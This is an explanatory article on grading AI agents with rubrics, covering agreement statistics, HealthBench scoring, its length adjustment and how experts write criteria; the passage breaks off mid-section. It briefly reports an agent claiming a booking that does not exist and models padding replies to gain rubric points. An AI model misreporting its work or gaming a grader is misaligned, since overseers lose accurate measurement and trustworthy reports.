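# Rubric-based evaluation of AI agents: expert-written criteria, conditional activation and the HealthBench model

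## What is a rubric, and why grade AI agents with one?

A rubric is a set of explicit criteria, with scoring rules, for judging a piece of work. Each criterion is one statement about the work. A grader, either a person or a computer model, marks it as met, not met or, where the rules allow, partly met. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and lab reports. AI developers now use them to score text written by large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and, increasingly, to score agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a database.

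### A task with no answer key

Suppose a patient who has just started a new blood pressure tablet writes to her clinic that she gets dizzy when she stands up. An agent reads the message, opens her health record, looks up the prescription and her recent readings, and drafts a reply. The full record of that run (messages, tool calls, tool results and the final reply) is the agent's trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a trajectory can end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

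Clinicians do not agree on a single correct reply to a message like the dizzy patient's. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) collected three expert replies to each of 40 partly synthetic patient messages. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have saved only about 24% of the editing. The clinicians agreed more on the kinds of thing a reply should contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or an explanation of a test result, with an overlap of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. A grader can therefore check a reply for these kinds of content, although there is no model answer to compare it with.

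Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty by listing the possible answers. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known medical example, MedQA, whose questions imitate the US licensing exam. They write that such tests give a useful early signal, but measure factual recall more than usefulness in practice, and usually at a single point in time. A model that can pick "dizziness on standing" from a list of side effects may still fail to open a patient's record to find out which drug the patient takes.

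Automatic comparison with a reference text does little better. Older metrics count the word sequences that two texts share, so they can give a correct answer a low score because of its phrasing. Newer ones compare meanings and handle paraphrase, but McKinney and colleagues warn that they can miss negations and numbers. Such a metric might, for example, rate "stop the tablets" and "do not stop the tablets" as very similar.

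A developer can't tell from an overall mark what to repair. If a nurse gives a drafted reply six out of ten, the reply may have been kind but got the dose wrong, or it may have had every fact right but never asked whether the patient had fainted. Seegmiller and colleagues found faults like these when they counted themes in replies with an automatic classifier. Three small language models with no special guidance asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, against 36% for clinicians, and offered a medical assessment in 89%, against 34%. An average mark would not separate these two habits. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which also covers drafting replies to patients, distinguishes 59 kinds of error in five domains.

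### From essay marking to language models

An overall mark also depends heavily on who gives it. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 essays by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, and nobody tried to align their standards. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation was random or came from individual readers' tastes, and five "schools of thought" about good writing explained most of the systematic differences. Diederich and his colleagues chose a mixed group of readers to expose disagreement, so their results are probably near the worst that overall marking produces.

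This kind of marking is holistic, meaning that the grader makes one judgement about the whole. A holistic rubric for a reply to the dizzy patient might read "Rate this reply from 1 to 10 for overall quality."

An analytic rubric marks each dimension of quality separately, for instance accuracy, safety and tone, each from 1 to 5. A developer who sees a low mark for safety and a high one for tone at least knows where to look. Diederich produced an analytic scale for student essays in 1966, one of the works that Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, thinks need reinterpreting.

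An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a single yes-or-no proposition, such as "The reply asks whether the patient has fainted." The grader decides "whether" a criterion is met, no longer "how much", as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) put it in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Their survey places HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test, which grades health conversations against physician-written criteria, among atomic rubrics.

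The meaning of "rubric" is not quite settled. Many educators reserve the word for a tool that describes what the work looks like at each level from weak to strong, and would call a set of yes-or-no items a checklist. AI researchers use the word more loosely. Chen and colleagues treat holistic marking more as a precursor of the rubric than as a type of rubric.

Rubrics also differ in how many tasks they cover. A shared rubric applies the same criteria to many tasks. For example, "The reply avoids unexplained medical terms" suits any patient's message. A task-specific rubric is written for a single task or conversation, so its criteria can name the facts of the case, as in "The reply identifies the new blood pressure tablet as a possible cause of the dizziness." *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the two as the same object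 at different levels of conditioning, since the criteria in a shared rubric are fixed before the writer sees the input, while those in a task-specific rubric are based on it. Both example criteria are atomic, so whether a rubric is shared or task-specific is a separate question from whether it is holistic, analytic or atomic.

Language model research repeated the move from overall marks to itemised ones, but faster. According to Chen and colleagues, developers relied largely on overall judgements until about 2023. The dominant training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turned people's preferences between answers into a single reward number, which could guide training but didn't show why one answer was preferred to another. Models then took on open-ended work for which a single number was too coarse. Models such as GPT-4 also became good enough to grade answers, so checking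 many answers against many criteria no longer required many human graders. From 2023 onwards, developers began to use rubrics to train models as well as test them. Shan and Shao write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, in which each criterion's score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added together.

### What a good rubric should look like

Chen and colleagues name four properties that a rubric should have. It should be explicit, meaning that its criteria are written out in plain language. It should be structured, so that the relations between criteria are clear, including which ones belong together. It should be decomposable into units that a grader can judge independently. "The reply is accurate and kind" fails this test because a grader has no right answer to give when a reply is kind but inaccurate. Finally, each criterion should be verifiable, meaning that different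 graders can check it and reach the same result. "Tells the patient to seek urgent care if she faints" is much easier to verify than "Shows appropriate concern."

These are ideals, and they conflict slightly. Criteria are rarely fully independent, since an agent that opens the wrong patient's record will fail half the list because of that one mistake. Verifiability also has a drawback. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse: a dose that is off by a tenth and a dose that is off by a factor of ten are both marked "not met", unless a separate criterion distinguishes them.

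Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, grade an agent much like the one in the example. The agent handles four consecutive requests from a physician, fetching data from real, de-identified hospital records and questioning a simulated patient. After each request, a language model checks the answer against several independent items. These cover whether the reported values are right, whether the clinical interpretation is sound, whether the answer makes proper use of what came earlier, and whether the agent has invented anything. The score is the fraction of items passed, so an answer that passes four out of five scores 0.8, and the failed item shows what was wrong.

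This kind of detail matters more for agents than for chatbots, because agents act in many steps and, as Anthropic points out, an early mistake can spread through the later ones. Agents also find solutions that the test's designer did not foresee. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, which got the customer a better result but failed the test as written. A rubric can allow such solutions if its criteria describe a good result rather than one way of reaching it. Code is better for checking facts such as whether a refund went through, because a short database query is quicker and cheaper than any judge and gives the same answer every time. Anthropic recommends combining code, model graders and people. Model graders with rubrics are useful for the parts that code cannot settle, such as whether the agent explained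 the refund clearly.

### Two measures of agreement

If a model is to do the grading, someone has to check that it grades as an expert would. The obvious statistic is the percentage of criteria on which the two agree, but some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

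Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One calls 6 of them abnormal (30%) and the other 9 (45%). They agree on 17 of the 20, so $p_o$ is 0.85. The chance term is the agreement expected if each doctor guessed without looking at the recordings but kept to the same proportions. Both would then say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, which adds up to 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, which means the doctors disagree about 31% as often as they would if they guessed in those proportions.

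Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer is the same, which is common with rubrics. Suppose two graders check 100 replies against an easy criterion, and each marks 95 as meeting it. They agree on 90 replies but disagree on all ten that either grader marked as failing. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, slightly above their actual agreement of 0.90, so kappa is about −0.05.

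Kappa suits verdicts such as met and not met. For scores on a continuous scale, such as a reply's total out of 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient. *We need to talk about reliability* explains that this coefficient estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things measured, rather than from error. If graders differ by a point or two while the replies differ by forty, the coefficient is close to 1. If graders differ by as much as the replies do, it is low. *Intraclass correlation* gives, with reservations, a common interpretation in which values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent. These labels are somewhat generous, since at 0.8, which counts as "good", the typical error can still be half as large as the true spread.

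An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement accounts for constant differences between graders, so an ordinary correlation, which ignores them, can't replace it. If a model always scores replies ten points below a physician, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match. The intraclass correlation also depends on which replies are graded. A grader who easily separates good replies from terrible ones may still get a low value on a batch of similar quality, because the replies differ so little.

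### Reliability, validity and coverage

Both statistics concern reliability, which is whether the score would be the same if someone else did the grading or the same grader did it again. Regrading one trajectory tests the grader and the rubric, but rerunning the task also brings in the agent's own inconsistency, which can be large. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt will succeed on all of three attempts only about 42% of the time, however good the rubric is.

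Validity, unlike reliability, is about whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a rubric for the reply to the dizzy patient had ten criteria on spelling, greeting, length and politeness. Two graders would agree on nearly all of them, but a reply that told her to double her dose could score full marks. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the principle from educational measurement that a score must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone is not enough. It considers the most serious failure to be a rubric that is clear and consistent but measures the wrong thing, and studies that report only how well graders agree are poorly suited to detecting this.

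Coverage, the share of what matters in a task that the rubric's criteria test, is part of validity. It is hard to measure because reviewers have to notice what is missing. In one experiment, Aich and colleagues deleted half of the criteria from each of 60 expert-written rubrics. A panel of simulated experts then judged, one criterion at a time, whether the remaining criteria were essential. The average judgment stayed about as favorable, because nothing was wrong with the criteria that remained. To detect missing criteria, a reviewer needs a separate account of what the task requires.

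Experts do not always agree on what a rubric should cover. Some of the clinicians who spoke to Seegmiller and colleagues thought that telling patients what to do if things get worse was not worth the burden on them, and agreement between clinicians on including such advice was close to nil, at 0.06. A rubric that requires the advice and one that omits it could both be perfectly reliable. Choosing between them requires a medical judgment about what matters, which kappa does not measure.

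## How does HealthBench turn physicians' criteria into a score?

OpenAI left that kind of medical judgment to 262 physicians who had practiced across 60 countries. HealthBench, released in May 2025, pairs 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 different criteria that these physicians wrote. The conversations span 49 languages and 26 specialties, and the users include both patients and clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some conversations are synthetic and others come from people deliberately trying to make a model fail, rather than from real chats, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

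Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. The physicians' rubric for that conversation lists what the reply should and should not do. Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). Positive criteria describe something good, such as advising the patient to see a doctor, while negative criteria describe faults. A reply that meets a negative criterion therefore loses points.

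### Scoring one reply

A language model grades the replies. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 for the 2025 results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a public re-implementation of the test, describes the process. The grader judges each criterion in a separate call, without seeing its earlier verdicts. Each call contains the whole conversation, one criterion and an instruction to return the verdict in a fixed format. Grading one reply takes perhaps 10 to 20 calls, so a run over all 5,000 conversations takes at least 50,000.

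The score of a reply is the number of points it earned divided by the number of positive points available:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j \, p_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}$$

Here $p_j$ is the point value of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Negative points can lower the numerator but are left out of the denominator. A reply scores 1 only if it meets every positive criterion and none of the negative criteria.

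The Inspect Evals documentation illustrates this with the case of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The six criteria below are invented examples from the documentation, and the verdicts are for a hypothetical reply that ignores her fear of needles and makes up a clinical fact.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
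|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 | Met | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | Met | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends asking a clinician about dosing | +4 | Met | +4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | Met | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | Not met | 0 |

The reply earns 16 of 22 possible points and loses 8 for the fabrication, leaving it with a score of 8/22, or 0.36. Without the fabrication, it would have scored 16/22, or 0.73.

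A score can also fall below zero. If the reply had explained why doctors prescribe insulin, made up a fact and done nothing else on the list, it would have scored (5 − 8)/22, or −0.14. The lowest possible score on this rubric is −10/22, or −0.45, for a reply that meets both negative criteria and none of the positive ones.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe a HealthBench case in which a clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. Their clinical assistant, DR. INFO, recommended fluids but gave no specific dose and did not mention calling anyone, so it scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. If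 it had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The omission made a difference of 20 points because the physicians had in effect counted it twice, once as a missed reward and once as a penalty.

How much a fault lowers the score also depends on the rubric's total positive points. The eight points deducted for the fabrication are more than a third of the insulin rubric's total, but on a rubric with 80 positive points the same deduction would lower the score by only 0.10. HealthBench then averages the scores, giving each conversation equal weight.

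### From 5,000 replies to one number

A model's overall score is its average score over all conversations, which Inspect Evals then clips to the range from 0 to 1. Because no reply can score above 1, clipping only changes negative averages, which become 0.

The final score depends on when negative scores are clipped to zero. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on one conversation and −0.4 on another. Its average is 0.1. If an evaluator clips each reply's score first, the −0.4 becomes 0 and the average rises to 0.3. Inspect Evals keeps the negative scores and clips only the final average, while Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode clips every reply's score. OpenAI's results suggest that it clips at the end. In a chart of 2025 scores, OpenAI gives its model GPT-4o 0.0 on the 1,000 hardest conversations. This is much more likely to be a negative average clipped to zero, because clipping each reply's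 score would produce 0.0 only if almost none of the 1,000 replies had earned a positive score.

Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company that makes DR. INFO, report a score of 0.68 for their assistant on those 1,000 conversations, against 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If their code matches their pseudocode, some of the gap comes from clipping each reply's score, which can raise an average but not lower it.

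The last step is to estimate how much the average might change with a different sample of conversations. Inspect Evals uses the bootstrap, which randomly draws a new list of the same length from the original scores, with repeats allowed, and records its mean. After 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation of those means is the standard error. The documentation's example has ten scores between 0.4 and 0.9 with a mean of 0.69. Their standard error should be about 0.05, although the documentation gives 0.08.

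In Inspect Evals' tests of real models, standard errors were about 0.02 on samples of 250 conversations. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so on all 5,000 conversations it would be a little under 0.005, or half a point on a scale of 100. This standard error measures only the variation that comes from which conversations are sampled. It doesn't reflect mistakes such as a grader that is too lenient or something the physicians left out of their rubrics, because the same mistakes recur in all 1,000 bootstrap samples.

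### Themes and axes

HealthBench breaks the total down in two ways. Themes sort the conversations by the kind of situation they present.

| Theme | What it tests | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapting advice to local diseases and resources | 21.9% |
| Responding under uncertainty | Expressing doubt when the case or the evidence is unclear | 21.4% |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Matching the language to a layperson or a clinician | 18.4% |
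| Context-seeking | Noticing missing details and asking for them | 11.9% |
| Emergency referrals | Recognizing an emergency without raising false alarms | 9.6% |
| Health data tasks | Summarizing notes, interpreting lab results, drafting documents | 9.5% |
| Response depth | Giving neither too little detail nor too much | 7.2% |

HealthBench groups its criteria into five axes by the quality they measure. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8% and instruction following for 4%. Context awareness covers noticing cues about the user's role or region and asking for clarification.

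To score one axis, Inspect Evals applies the same formula only to the criteria with that label. In the insulin example, the accuracy criteria are the explanation (+5) and the fabrication (−8). The reply that scored 0.36 overall scores (5 − 8)/5, or −0.60, on accuracy.

None of the five axes is called safety, so the criteria physicians wrote about danger are spread across the axes. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is running short of oxygen. The reply should recommend emergency care early and clearly, and this criterion counts towards completeness. A low completeness score can therefore mean that a model left out background reading or that it failed to recommend emergency care.

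### Consensus, Hard and the test of the grader

HealthBench Consensus, one of two subsets OpenAI also released, keeps only criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, covering 34 important behaviors in 3,671 conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but these 34 recur across many, so they work more like a shared rubric. Results on this subset are often reported as error rates, because failing one of these criteria probably means the model made a real mistake.

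HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time did badly. OpenAI's researchers chose them to leave room for models to improve.

A further dataset tests the grader. It contains 60,896 cases, each made up of a fixed reply, a criterion and the verdicts of several physicians. The grader gives its own verdict, and Inspect Evals compares it with the physicians' majority using a statistic called macro F1. F1 is computed separately for each verdict. For "met", it combines precision (how many of the grader's "met" verdicts the physicians shared) with recall (how many of the physicians' "met" verdicts the grader found):

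$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Like Cohen's kappa, it is low for a grader that always gives the more common answer. If physicians mark 80% of cases as met, a grader that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

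### The results in 2025

OpenAI's best model at launch, o3, scored 0.60, followed by xAI's Grok 3 with 0.54. The table gives some 2025 scores from OpenAI's chart and Inspect Evals, on a scale of 100.

| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 52 | 19 | 92 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 35 | 2 | 88 |
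| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost 28 points apart on the full set but only about 4 points apart on the Consensus subset. Both models usually did what physicians agree is essential, and o3 did better on the other rubric criteria.

OpenAI also had physicians write replies, and those who worked without AI scored 0.13. Physicians who could see replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models scored 0.31 and improved on the models' replies. When physicians could see replies from the April 2025 models, they scored 0.48 and the models alone scored 0.49, so their editing made no measurable improvement.

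The score of 0.13 is a poor measure of how good doctors are because, as OpenAI acknowledged, doctors do not normally answer medical questions in long chat messages. The scoring probably widened the gap, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness and a correct three-sentence answer misses most of the available points. The comparison between edited and unedited replies is more informative because in both cases the physician started from the kind of text that scores well under the rubrics.

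Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each reply against physician-written criteria was a very good way to run evaluations like HealthBench. He said HealthBench concentrates on situations outside health systems and saw it as a complement to MedHELM, Stanford's own benchmark of clinical tasks.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's next version moved closer to clinicians' work. HealthBench Professional appeared in April 2026 and has only 525 tasks, but they come from conversations that physicians actually had with ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, puts 256 of them under care consultation, such as weighing possible diagnoses or treatments. Another 142 concern writing and documentation, and 78 concern medical research. (These add up to 476, which leaves 49 tasks unaccounted for.)

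The project drew on 190 physicians in 50 countries. Most of the final tasks come from physicians using the system in good faith for routine clinical or academic work. About a third come from red teaming, in which physicians tried to provoke errors. The physician who held the conversation also wrote the rubric and rated the model's answer from 1 to 7. Another physician then reviewed the task for realism, difficulty and rubric quality, and a final round of adjudication resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the medical content was correct. At least three physicians worked on every task. OpenAI chose the final tasks from 15,079 candidates, favoring difficult ones by a factor of about 3.5, so a model that scores 45 can still perform well in ordinary use.

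The points still run from −10 to +10. GPT-5.4, a more capable model than GPT-4.1, grades the replies. In its main comparisons, OpenAI averages the scores of eight replies per task to reduce the effect of chance.

The human baseline is also more demanding. OpenAI gave each task to a physician from the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and access to the internet and medical databases but no AI. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product built on GPT-5.4, still outscored the physicians in all three kinds of work, by 51.0 to 42.7 in care consultation, 67.0 to 56.3 in research, and 64.1 to 32.1 in writing. GPT-5.4 alone scored 34.6 in writing, barely more than the physicians, so the model alone accounts for little of that lead. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, lists overall scores of 59 for the product and 48.1 for the model alone.

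On typical good-faith tasks, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7, but on difficult ones there was no significant difference between them. OpenMFM notes that OpenAI's physicians judged difficulty by how OpenAI's own models performed, so the task selection may affect other companies' models differently. The tasks also leave out work inside electronic health records, where many clinical agents will operate.

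### Correcting for length

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can gain points by writing more even if the extra text makes the reply less useful to a busy clinician. Negative criteria are at best a partial check, since they cover only the faults that physicians thought to list.

OpenAI's remedy is to subtract the typical benefit of length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), explains that the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the effect. A reply of 2,000 characters receives no adjustment. Longer replies lose points in proportion to the excess, and shorter ones gain:

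$$s_{\text{adj}} = s_{\text{raw}} - r \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

Here $L$ is the length in characters and $r$ is a rate that OpenAI sets for each dataset. On a scale of 100, the rate is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for the original HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard and 0.20 for Consensus. The low rate for Consensus makes sense, because a model that omits something as basic as an emergency referral will rarely fix the omission by writing more.

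GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a raw score of 68.2 on HealthBench Professional, with replies averaging 3,185 characters. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the 1,185 characters above 2,000 lower its score by about 3.5 points, to 64.7. The penalty roughly cancels the points a model would gain by padding its replies. OpenMFM reports that raising the verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points, and the penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points.

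The length adjustment is large enough to change rankings. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has a higher raw score than Astra, 58.4 against 56.9. But GPT-5.5 wrote 2,313 characters on average and Astra 1,760, and after the adjustment Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5. The ranking therefore depends on a rate that OpenAI estimated from its own models, and another company's models may gain more or less from extra length. The adjustment is also linear, so it would give an empty reply a 12-point bonus on the original HealthBench. It is reasonable only near the lengths at which models normally write.

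### Scores in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports scores for all four versions. Each cell below gives the length-adjusted score, with the raw score in brackets.

| Dataset | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
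| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

Across these three models, the Professional score rises by almost 13 points and the original HealthBench score by less than 2, while the Consensus score has stopped changing. The everyday ChatGPT models show the same pattern. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the adjusted score rose by 15.6 points on Professional, 8.5 on Hard, 3.6 on the original HealthBench and 0.8 on Consensus.

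OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the best models. Above this level, score differences mostly reflect disputable criteria and grading errors rather than better answers. The company recommends HealthBench Professional instead and says that gains on that benchmark have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better.

Flat scores alone don't establish that, though it may well be right for the full set. Ravichandran and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 46 on Hard in 2025. Astra's raw score a year later is 34.2, so the ceiling on Hard must be well above the latest models' scores. Shorter answers could plausibly explain the drop, since at 3.92 points per 500 characters, about 1,500 extra characters would make up the whole difference.

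Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The software company Vellum lists length-adjusted Professional scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.4 for Astra. OpenAI later corrected the Astra figure to 64.7 after finding a misconfiguration in its test. The benchmark tracker LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's results are not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards, because the scoring differs. A HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset and grader were used and how the scoring treated length.

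### MentalHealthBench

In September 2026 OpenAI applied the method to mental health with MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI argues that most earlier tests in this area concentrated on emergencies, used broad, predefined criteria, and gave little information about how a model handles the far more common conversations about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or a friend in trouble.

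The available counts for MentalHealthBench come from a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). It lists 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, 5,262 weighted criteria and experts from 22 countries. The conversations cover non-acute, high-risk and emergency situations, and the users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. If the figures are right, each conversation has about four criteria, less than half as many as in HealthBench, so a single verdict by the grader changes a reply's score much more.

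By October, OpenAI was reporting results on the new benchmark alongside HealthBench, with separate sections for it in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The new benchmark is easy to confuse with *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which came out a month earlier. *HealthBench-Psych* consists of mental health conversations that were already in HealthBench and that clinicians then reviewed, so that a model's performance in this specialty can be seen separately from its overall average.

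## How is expert judgement turned into usable criteria?

HealthBench's physicians had to put their judgment into sentences that a language model could mark as met or not met. Teams that build rubrics in other fields follow much the same steps. They choose experts and tasks, and ask the experts what a good answer must contain or avoid. They split the experts' replies into atomic criteria, worded so that a grader needs no outside knowledge. A second expert reviews the list, the team tries it on real outputs, and its writers revise it.

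### Choosing the experts and the tasks

*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work from ByteDance's Seed team, describes the early steps in detail. It has 1,346 tasks in seven fields, including law, finance and healthcare. Every contributor had at least three years of practical experience, passed an exam in their field and then completed a trial task that a senior annotator reviewed. Each could submit at most three tasks, so no small group could dominate the benchmark. Contributors described a situation from their own work, the background a reader would need and the output they wanted. They also wrote a reference answer.

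An internal panel then removed tasks that were easy for current models and tasks whose success depended on personal preference. Removing the preference-based tasks makes grading more reliable but narrows what the benchmark measures. Choosing between a cautious and an aggressive contract clause is part of a lawyer's job, but a task that tested this choice would probably be removed for lacking objective success criteria.

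### Asking for criteria

Experts asked "What makes a good answer?" often reply in general terms, so it helps to ask more specific questions. The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests three sources of criteria: the task itself, including things the user expects but doesn't state; the way models behave, such as errors they have made before; and outside standards, such as statutes and professional guidelines.

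In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote the criteria from the user's instruction without seeing any answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked. They also included requirements that the instruction only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items.

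An expert who writes criteria without having seen a model's answers will miss some of the ways those answers go wrong. One HealthBench rubric deducts 10 points for telling a woman in labor to carry out obstetric maneuvers that she could not perform on herself. Few physicians would think to penalize this unless they had seen a model suggest it.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

That rubric, which *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces in full, is for a conversation about urgency. A woman writes that she is in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. A physician might first note that the ideal reply "handles urgency appropriately," but two graders could easily disagree about whether a reply does this. Asking the physician what an appropriate reply would say makes the criterion checkable. The table shows one possible result, adapted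 from the physicians' criteria.

| Question to the physician | Criterion |
|---|---|
| What should she do? | Tells her to have the staff arrange transport to a hospital if a complication arises |
| What counts as a complication? | Names heavy bleeding as a warning sign |
| | Names labor that stops progressing as a warning sign |
| How fast must she act? | Says that time is critical once a complication starts |
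| What advice would be dangerous? | Tells her to wait and see whether a complication resolves (negative points) |
| What can she not do herself? | Tells her to perform a maneuver that needs a second person (negative points) |

A grader with no medical training could mark most of these from the reply alone. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar contrast. To check "include all relevant clinical facts", a grader has to know all of those facts. A criterion that asks for guidance on the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg is far more specific, but the grader still has to know the right dose unless the criterion also states the safe range.

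*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, sets four rules for criteria. Each criterion should have an explicit pass condition, test only one requirement, need no outside reference, and make sense without any other criterion. The rules are strict for a practical reason, which is that the grader receives only the reply and one criterion, without the user's question. It could not mark a criterion such as "recommends the right drug for her condition."

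Physicians don't always follow such rules. In the labor rubric, one 8-point criterion lists seven complications after "such as", so a grader has to guess how many the reply must mention.

### Review, pilot and revision

The same rubric shows why a second expert is useful. One criterion awards 7 points for saying that hydration, walking and light pressure may help a prolonged labor to progress. Another deducts 10 points for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A reply that earns the 7 points could easily lose the 10 as well. An author adding criteria one at a time can miss a conflict like this, but a reviewer reading the whole list has a good chance of catching it.

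For *Xpertbench*, at least one other expert in the same field checked every criterion for factual accuracy, clarity, atomicity and weight. The reviewer sent faulty criteria back until the author had fixed them, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators write each rubric independently, then had a senior reviewer merge them and keep only the consensus criteria.

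Keeping only consensus criteria removes personal taste, but it can also remove an important point that only one expert noticed. For example, Seegmiller and colleagues' clinicians were so divided about advice on what to do if symptoms get worse that a consensus rule would often delete it. HealthBench Professional's adjudication round is a better model for such cases, provided the adjudicator asks both experts for their reasons. If one of them simply forgot the advice, the criterion should stay. If they disagree about its value, the rubric writers have to decide whether to include it.

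The pilot comes next. Tkachenko and colleagues automate it, but human authors could use the same checks. They collect replies from a strong model and a weak one, and calculate for each criterion

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weak model}.$$

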